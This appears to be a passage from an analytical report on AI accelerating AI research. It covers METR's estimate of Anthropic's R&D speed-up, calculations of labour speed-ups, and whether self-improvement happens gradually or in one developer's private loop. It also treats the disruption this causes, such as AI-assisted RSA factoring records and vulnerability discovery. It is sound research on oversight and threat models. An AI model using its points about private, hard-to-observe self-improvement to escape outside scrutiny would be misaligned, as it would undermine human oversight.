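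Surveys can cover work other than coding, but people judge their own speed poorly. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The question can also be ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as the gain a company without AI would get if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. An employee who finishes one piece of code in a quarter of the usual time might also report a fourfold speed-up, but that would be a much smaller gain. Redwood Research doubted that Anthropic's models had reached a fourfold speed-up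 by the stricter definition.

A controlled experiment would avoid relying on people's impressions, but it needs participants who are willing to do some of their work without AI. METR (2026) found that selection effects, including in the choice of tasks, were distorting its experiments with software developers. If developers leave out the tasks they would least like to do without AI, the study misses the work where AI helps most. METR proposed shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

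### Comparing trends before and after a date

Benchmark trends measure the models a company produces, so they reflect research acceleration more closely than staff productivity does. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the usual method. An analyst fits one straight line to scores before a chosen date and another to scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 15 points a year before the date and 30 after it, the ratio is 2.

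More chips, better data, new staff and AI assistance could all produce the same speed-up, so this ratio does not show why progress sped up. The ratio also depends on the date chosen and on whether a point means the same at the top of the scale as lower down. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Current models also get nearly everything right on many tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

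### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to combine these methods is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

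The team also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR dated models by when most employees could use them. This date matters because a model can help with research for months before the public sees it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

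The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

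Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. Including newer, unreleased models makes this less likely and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A mixture of the two is still possible, since dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well.

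### How much of the change comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. They called this judgement substantially uncertain.

The interviews suggest how AI could have such an effect. One researcher said that turning an idea into working code used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people tried far more ideas with AI assistance. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. The twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

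If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for only part of the change, AI has sped up research less than twofold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the speed-up at 1.7, far higher than they had forecast three months earlier. If AI's share is 80 per cent, treating the overall speed-up as a product of factors gives about the same answer (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), and counting the share as a fraction of the added pace gives 1.8. This difference matters much less than METR's uncertainty about both the doubling and the 80 per cent.

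*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers described only "signs of life" in that direction.

### Why the estimate falls to 1.4

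METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One of the two possible reasons it offered is that Anthropic's figures for the earlier period were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. In that case, the true acceleration would be closer to 1.4.

The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A model tuned to a test can score higher on it than you would expect from its general ability. Including many such models could distort the scale, so 1.9 might still be the better estimate for Anthropic.

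Both explanations concern how well the index measures progress, and either could be true even if other developers have also sped up. The lower figure is therefore poor evidence that only Anthropic has sped up. It is also poor evidence that every developer has sped up by a factor of 1.4, because combining developers can hide differences in timing.

For example, suppose developer A improved by 20 points a year both before and after October 2025, while developer B went from 10 points a year to 20. A's ratio is 1 and B's is 2. Their combined pace rose from 30 points a year to 40, a ratio of 1.33. B only caught up with A's pace, but someone who saw only the ratios might conclude that B had found something A lacked.

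Epoch AI found that the best score across all developers began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of METR's earlier period comes after that change. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that the 2024 change was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's own scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so the later change might have come from Anthropic adopting large-scale reasoning training a year or so after OpenAI.

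This is the most serious challenge to METR's conclusion about AI's role. METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI is now sustaining the faster pace. A new training method could also sustain it, as seems to have happened at OpenAI. The evidence METR used to choose between these explanations is largely secret. Outsiders would need separate trends for each developer, including unreleased models, and the date each adopted the same training methods to tell whether the speed-up is limited to some developers.

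### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

A company whose progress has doubled because of AI must have sped up its researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the labour speed-up at Anthropic is about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The calculation has four steps:

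1. **Overall progress has doubled because of better algorithms.** This takes METR's central estimate and assumes that training compute is growing no faster than before.
2. **Algorithms must therefore improve more than twice as fast.** Suppose a normal year brings 100 units of progress, half from algorithms and half from compute. A doubled pace brings 200 units. Compute still supplies 50, so algorithms must supply 150, three times as many as before. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
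3. **Labour must speed up by the square of that number.** Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to *L*^½ *E*^½, where *L* is labour and *E* is computing power for experiments. If *E* grows no faster than usual, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
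4. **The speed-up must keep growing.** Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. After several months, it takes more help from AI to keep progress at the doubled pace. Cotra therefore raises the range of 4 to 9 to a rough figure of 10.

This is a speed-up in Redwood Research's strict sense, equivalent to giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

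The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table shows the result of applying the second and third steps to several starting estimates, assuming algorithms supply half of ordinary progress. It leaves out the adjustment for easy discoveries.

| Overall pace compared with before | Required pace of algorithmic progress | Required labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, the low end of METR's range | 1.6 | 2.6 |
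| 1.4, with all developers' models included | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7, the AI-caused part according to Lifland and colleagues | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2, METR's central estimate | 3 | 9 |
| 3, the high end of METR's range | 5 | 25 |

The third step is the least secure. If labour accounted for two-thirds of the research process instead of half, tripling algorithmic progress would take only a 5.2-fold labour speed-up. If labour accounted for a third, it would take a 27-fold speed-up.

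Cotra's formula also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments at 1, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates ranged from about zero to 2.58. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double algorithmic progress. If METR is right about the doubling and about AI's share, either experiments are easier to replace with labour than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI has helped researchers get more from each one.

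Cotra notes that ten is close to the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's staff poll. This agreement is weak evidence, given METR's view of the poll and the wide range in the table. The calculation is more useful for showing that doubling the pace of overall progress is a far bigger change than doubling staff productivity.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

There is also evidence of a change at a second developer, OpenAI. In November, it published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that,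 about 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

The ratio is so high partly because the earlier pace was so low. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models became much better in that time, but nearly all of the improvement came from later stages of training. A sevenfold change in loss therefore does not mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast.

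OpenAI may also have been catching up on delayed work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said combined two years of research. Two years of ordinary human research, followed by several larger training runs, could produce a sharp bend in the graph without any help from AI. This explanation fits the timing well, but AI may still have helped develop the latest models.

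The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of the measurement, as Ord has suggested. During this period, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the loss. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of text is small.

In December, Kaplan (2026) published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This curve also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Models gain much of their skill in science and programming during that stage.

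The break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader measures of capability, the Epoch index and METR's own measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. A model could predict text much better than its predecessor but gain less from extra reasoning.

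The mismatch also matters for the argument about Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily, yet the company's progress on these measures has not clearly sped up again. AI assistance may so far have only replaced fading gains from reasoning training, but a company's heavy use of AI is not enough to show that its models are improving faster than they otherwise would.

### Objections to the Anthropic evidence

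Anthropic controlled much of the evidence in METR's assessment. It could decline individual requests, and it redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

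METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, received more access than it had expected, and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This makes it less likely that Anthropic simply chose the answer, but it does not let anyone else check it. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

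The restriction to well-specified tasks is harder to address. A model can become much better at solving problems with clear solutions while improving slowly at choosing which problem to study. Some AI research is well-specified, such as making training code run faster, so progress there can still speed up development of the next model. It is unknown how far this progress carries over to open-ended research.

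Critics can also point to Anthropic's commercial interest in reporting a high number, since the company was about to sell shares to the public and accelerating progress would appeal to investors. But Anthropic also had reason to report a low number, because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August, it said that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

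By November, Anthropic was telling investors it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. On this point at least, the outside evaluators saw more acceleration than the company had announced.

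### People and models working together

The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI is consistent with one developer's staff and models working together on the next model, and Google's internal figures suggest that it uses AI in a similar way. None of this evidence describes a lone system rewriting itself. At Anthropic, people still direct the research, and AI lets them test more of their ideas. At OpenAI, agents finish many short tasks but fail at more than half of those that would take a person a few hours.

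AI is speeding up AI research at several developers at once, each with its own models. Two months before METR reported on Anthropic, OpenAI had described how AI was speeding up its own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Losing one company would therefore not stop automated research, although it might slow progress at the frontier. The current situation is closer to several partly centralised efforts running side by side than to either route in its pure form.

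Anthropic said it was redacting information that could help other developers go faster, and Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, defended the decision on those grounds. If the company is right, it knows methods that would also work for its rivals but that they do not yet know. Its present advantage would then depend more on secrecy than on having a system whose improvements would not work in anyone else's, and it would shrink as the methods leaked or rivals found them independently.

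## Judging how disruptive many separate improvements can be

How disruptive AI progress is depends on whether work, security and institutions change faster than people can adapt. Faster research inside a few laboratories is not enough to show that they will. A large technical gain can go almost unnoticed if people are ready for it. But a small one can be disruptive if it removes the last obstacle to a use, so the distributed route can cause sudden change without a dramatic leap by any one developer.

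### Costs that fall past a threshold

Businesses usually adopt AI for a task once it costs less than whatever they use now. The price can fall smoothly for years with little effect, then become low enough that thousands of businesses want to switch.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

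Suppose 1,000 firms each pay a person $2 to deal with a complaint, and each would switch to AI at some price between $1.50 and $2. If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, all the firms switch within about six weeks as it crosses that range. If their switching prices range from 2 cents to $2, the switch takes nearly two years. The price falls equally smoothly in both cases, so forecasting a sudden change requires knowing how similar the users are as well as how fast AI is getting cheaper.

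Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new ability falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, the number of developers affects how soon customers benefit. A developer with no close rivals could become far more efficient and still keep its prices high.

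*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the annual price decline, ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold depending on the test and the level of performance. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that prices may also be a poor guide to costs, since investors let AI companies sell at a loss.

Benchmark costs also leave out the time people spend checking answers. If an AI answer costs 10 cents and checking it takes 50 cents' worth of a person's time, making the AI ten times cheaper only reduces the total from 60 cents to 51. The next large saving has to come from answers that need less checking.

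### Several tasks that become usable together

Quality also has thresholds. When many models are slightly too weak for a task, a modest improvement across the industry makes most of them usable within a few months. The security company Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models on finding and exploiting software flaws. In 2026 every model completed the basic research tasks and half could produce working attacks by themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. A year earlier, 55 per cent of models had failed the research tasks and 93 per cent had failed to develop a working attack. Once so many models have an ability, no single developer can remove it by withdrawing a product.

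One improvement to a general model can also affect many fields. A developer that makes its model better at programming improves every product that runs on the model, including products in fields its staff know nothing about. Better coding agents contributed to new results in code-breaking, video games and software security during 2026. People in those fields may have been surprised separately by what was largely the same improvement.

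Models have not yet reached other thresholds. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test in which none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If a later model meets it, many kinds of office work could become easier to automate at about the same time, though models are unlikely to reach it on every task at once.

### The last missing step

Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour. If AI takes over nine of them and does them instantly, the job still takes an hour, so the most it can speed up is tenfold. Automating the tenth step removes that limit, and the speed then depends on the machines. If AI needs a minute for each step, the speed-up grows like this:

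| Steps automated | Time to finish the job | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 5 | 5 hours 5 minutes | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2 hours 8 minutes | 4.7 |
| 9 | 1 hour 9 minutes | 8.7 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 60 |

The tenth improvement saves 59 minutes, the same as each of the others, but it makes the whole job almost seven times faster. It also lets a firm increase output just by adding machines. With only nine steps automated, output still depends on how many people are available, and 100 workers can finish at most 800 jobs in an eight-hour day.

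Ten different firms could each supply one of the ten steps, and none would need to plan to automate the whole job. An observer who had seen modest effects from the first nine improvements might expect the same from the tenth.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the last step will soon be automated too. The steps left to people are often the hardest to automate, such as deciding whether a result is good enough. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, so people still had to judge the code even though it had become quick to write.

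### The RSA records

RSA, a common form of encryption, is secure only if nobody can work out which two prime numbers were multiplied to make a public key. Researchers test its strength by trying to factor published challenge numbers. In 2020 a team factored one of them, the 829-bit RSA-250. This took about 2,700 core-years of computing, spread over tens of thousands of machines and a few months, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

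That record stood for over six years before staff at two AI companies broke it twice in 16 days. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*).

Neither man used a new mathematical method. Lu's computation ran an established algorithm on open-source software, which Cognition's Devin agents helped adapt for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI. kjfriedo's summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, puts the main computation at about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. Lu estimated that the most expensive stage was about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known performance. Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years,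 according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

It is unclear how much of the gain came from AI. Scientific American initially reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, though it noted conflicting accounts. Faster chips and access to idle GPUs also helped, and skilled programmers could have adapted the software without agents. The agents probably reduced the work enough for one person to attempt this tedious project.

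The records came close to the important threshold of 1,024 bits. By the standard formula for this algorithm, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about thirty times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. At the efficiency of Weis's run, it would take 900 GPU-years, or a month on about 11,000 GPUs if the last stage could use so many chips efficiently. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis thinks many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys.

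Websites were ready for this because they stopped relying on 1,024-bit keys more than ten years ago and now use at least 2,048 bits, as McPherrin (2026) explains in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring site, estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the September record, but old equipment that still uses short keys lacks that margin.

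### Video games and hurricanes

AI disrupted the hobby of rebuilding video games much more. Hobbyists work backwards from a finished game to write source code that produces the same program. This used to take volunteer teams years. In March 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR was still testing whether Claude Opus 4.6 could re-create two card games in text form, a related but easier task. By October, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild commercial games. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026) reports that the site decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

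*Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that decompiling games suits AI agents because a program can automatically compare each attempt with the original game, so an agent can keep trying without waiting for a person to judge the result. The volunteers had also valued learning and working together. Getting the code faster did not replace that, and the loss would hardly show up in national economic statistics.

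Hurricane forecasting has improved greatly without comparable upheaval. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, according to AFP (2026) in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a model whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Lowry (2026) found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths up to 30 per cent better than the centre's official forecasts at five days.

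The extra day's warning was valuable, but using it did not require a new kind of institution. The centre's forecasters already compared several models and could give the new one more weight as it proved reliable. They still issued the forecast, and emergency services received better information through channels they already used.

### METR's study of discoveries

These cases are memorable, so they may give a misleading picture of AI's overall effect. A broader test is *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a METR study from August in which Cunningham and Rush (2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries since January 2026. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI.

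The clearest change was in software security. The annual pace in this table assumes that reports continue at the same rate for the rest of the year:

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Annual pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

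The largest ratios come from small numbers, and AI is credited in only 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's 2026 reports. Some of the increase may come from companies spending more on searching for flaws. But minor flaws cannot explain all of it, because Epoch AI (2026) counts about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

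A reported flaw does not always lead to an attack. Cunningham and Rush cite figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that flaws known to have been exploited rose by 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, while all reported flaws rose by 45 per cent. Stewart also cites Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents stayed flat after the release of Claude Fable 5. These figures are not yet reassuring, because attackers may exploit a flaw months or years after its discovery. So far, the disruption has mainly affected the people who receive the reports and fix the flaws. Forescout notes that HackerOne, which manages payments to people who report flaws, paused some of this work as AI-assisted discovery grew.

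Mathematics had probably accelerated too. New combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers don't necessarily mean more important discoveries. AI had also helped solve three problems on well-known lists, and in November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on several of those lists.

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including work on the chess program Stockfish and the nanoGPT contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI was credited with five contributions to nanoGPT, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total gain. In a similar image-recognition contest, an AI system cut the record time by 23 per cent, which was not unusual by past standards.

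The flat result matters for choosing between the routes because better algorithms are how AI research would speed itself up. AI may still be worse at improving algorithms than at finding security flaws, or companies may be keeping their improvements private. Security researchers normally report flaws so they can be repaired, but an AI company may gain more by keeping a training method secret. Public records therefore cannot show whether progress is slow everywhere or fast inside a few laboratories. AI agents collected and analysed the study's data, and Cunningham and Rush expect some mistakes remain.

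### Why the economic effects could be slow

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will transform the economy over decades. It separates improvements in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they had rearranged their factories and retrained their workers, which took decades.

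Legal responsibility can slow adoption further. A hospital that acts on an AI's advice may be liable for harm if the advice is wrong, so it has good reason to test a new system for longer than a hobbyist would. Physical work also adds delays. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects physical parts of scientific research to advance proportionally less than digital ones by 2030, although it expects strong incentives to overcome the bottlenecks.

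Economic data from 2026 mostly fit this view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use it little or not at all. They find small, mixed effects on jobs and small effects on productivity. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

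Even the enormous spending on data centres has had a limited effect on output. Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that this spending had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP, but imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. Including the effect of the related rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 per cent.

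Furman used a Federal Reserve model to estimate how much the boom adds to demand. He left out any increase in what workers can produce, so those figures don't measure how useful AI is at work. He sees early signs of such an increase, but calls them "debatable and not large". National totals can also hide disruption in parts of the economy. For example, a small occupation could disappear while GDP kept growing normally.

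The slow history of electricity may not be a good guide either. An office can get a better AI model through software it already uses, without rearranging a building. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. According to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, estimates of AI's effect range from a few percentage points of GDP over a decade to considerably more if AI speeds up innovation. The normal-technology view is more convincing for organisations that have to change many things together than for individuals who can use a new tool on their own.

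### What separates disruption from absorption

Much of the difference between the 2026 cases comes from whether people could use the new ability without anyone's approval and whether those affected had the spare capacity to handle it.

| Case | Could outsiders act without approval? | Was there room to absorb the change? | Effect by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring records | Yes | Yes, websites already used much longer keys | Little change for the web |
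| Rebuilding video games | Yes | Little, since the community relied on slow shared work | A central site announced its closure |
| Hurricane forecasts | Forecasters controlled official use | Yes, they already compared several models | Better forecasts from the same service |
| Finding software flaws | Yes | Limited by how fast people could make repairs | Heavy pressure on repair and reward systems |

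People can also check the results of all four tasks objectively. They can multiply factors to confirm that they produce the original number, and they can soon compare a forecast with the actual weather. This helps explain why AI improved quickly at these tasks, but not why some of the changes caused more disruption than others.

Observers can look for the two conditions before the next improvement arrives. For example, a company that needs 30 days to repair a flaw can handle reports that arrive at a steady rate, but it falls behind if AI triples that rate and the repair team stays the same size. If AI also speeds up the repairs, the extra reports may cause little trouble.

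The number of developers affects both conditions. When dozens of firms sell an ability, a cautious institution cannot prevent others from using it. But competing firms also tend to release improvements in smaller steps, which gives people more chances to adjust.

### Whether one self-improving system would face the same limits

A single self-improving system could avoid some of these delays in its own research. Its developer would not have to persuade thousands of firms to reorganise before using a better research tool. The developer could also develop every step of a process before releasing any of them. In the ten-step example, customers would then go from no speed-up to a sixtyfold one in a single release, even if the steps had taken years to develop. Outsiders could therefore see a more sudden change than if ten firms had released the same steps one at a time.

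Better software could also reduce the need for construction. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. If a system became ten times as efficient, one campus could do the work of ten, saving roughly $370 billion in construction.

The developer would still need the original campus and electricity to run it. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the capital spending of five large technology companies will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so builders increasingly depend on outside finance. Power supplies and suitable sites have become as important to expansion as better models and chips. A self-improving system might quickly design a better power station, but people or robots would still have to build it.

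Outside the laboratory, the system would depend on other people's decisions much as many separate developers do. A company may invent a drug in a week, but regulators may require evidence of its effects over five years of treatment. A much more capable system could find better substitutes for slow experiments, run more experiments in parallel or help regulators assess the results. This could shorten the delays considerably, but the system would avoid them entirely only where it needed neither physical changes nor anyone else's consent.

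## Forecasting progress on each route

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a past trend, which works only while the process behind the trend stays the same. On the distributed route, the trend comes from many groups, so a surprise at one of them makes little difference to the total. The hard part is predicting how their results will combine. On the centralised route, the trend comes from one company, and outsiders have to judge its progress from what it chooses to reveal.

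### Why many separate advances add up to a smooth trend

Suppose 100 research groups each have a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement in any quarter, and every improvement is worth the same. On average, the field gains ten improvements a quarter. If the groups' results are independent, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is the square root of 100 × 0.1 × 0.9, or three. In most quarters, the field therefore gains between seven and thirteen improvements.

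One developer with a 10 per cent chance each quarter of making a single advance worth 100 of the small ones would have the same average pace, but about a two-in-three chance of making no progress in a whole year. When the advance came, it would bring ten quarters' worth of progress at once.

No real developer is that erratic, because a large company tests many ideas and the results partly average out. The number of independent attempts matters more than the number of companies. An automated laboratory might make thousands of attempts, but copies of one model share the same biases, as Trammell notes, so many of those attempts could fail for the same reason.

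### When the averaging fails

Separate companies are not fully independent either. They read the same papers, aim at the same benchmarks and buy the same chips. Even a weak correlation between their results removes most of the smoothness. This table continues the example above, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two groups (0 means independence and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together):

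| Number of groups | Average improvements a quarter | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 (30% of the average) | 9.9 (99%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 949 (95%) |

Having 100 times as many groups makes the total ten times steadier relative to its average if the groups are independent, but makes almost no difference with the weak correlation.

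A shared supplier is one cause of correlation, since a better model can improve every product that runs on it. A forecaster who treats 500 such products as independent evidence is mostly counting the same trend repeatedly.

Shared methods have a similar effect, although lags between developers weaken it. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up when they adopted large-scale reasoning training, but more than a year apart. If they had adopted it in the same quarter, the field's overall trend would have changed more abruptly.

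The averaging also fails if a few advances are much larger than the rest, because a change as large as the transformer would stand out however many small improvements came with it. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain they estimated to two changes.

Finally, averaging applies to quantities that add up, but some uses of AI need every part to work. In the ten-step job described earlier, someone who did not know that a firm could combine the steps would have missed the sudden gain from the last one, even with accurate forecasts of all ten.

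### Why one developer's progress is harder to see

Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and uses each one privately for three months before releasing it. Its pace of progress doubles just after it finishes model A. Outsiders see model A three months later, and nothing looks unusual. Nine months after the change they see model B, which is better than expected, but the improvement could be a one-time jump. Only the release of model C, 15 months after the change, shows that the faster pace has continued. By then the company has made as much progress as 30 months at its old pace would have produced.

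If five companies with staggered releases had all sped up, outsiders would see a new model about every five weeks, so they could tell much sooner whether the first surprising result was part of a pattern.

A company's own statements may not fill the gap. Anthropic's public report in August put its speed-up below a factor of two, but Brinsa quotes a less certain line from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Private access doesn't remove all the uncertainty. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

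A self-improvement loop is also hard to forecast when it is near a threshold. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to *k* further units in the next round, like the neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor example. If *k* is 0.8, one initial unit eventually grows to five, because the total is 1/(1 − *k*). At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.95 it is twenty. At 1 or above, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. If *k* is estimated at 0.95, give or take 0.1, the forecast ranges from a total of about seven to growth without limit.

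Estimates for AI research are less precise than that. With Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, the comparable number is about 0.6, but it rises to about 1.3 if algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Many developers that share their results could cross the same threshold together. A single company could cross it in private, but a group of companies would depend on methods and products that they can obtain from one another, which would also give outsiders more to measure.

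### The argument over whether gradual progress gives warning

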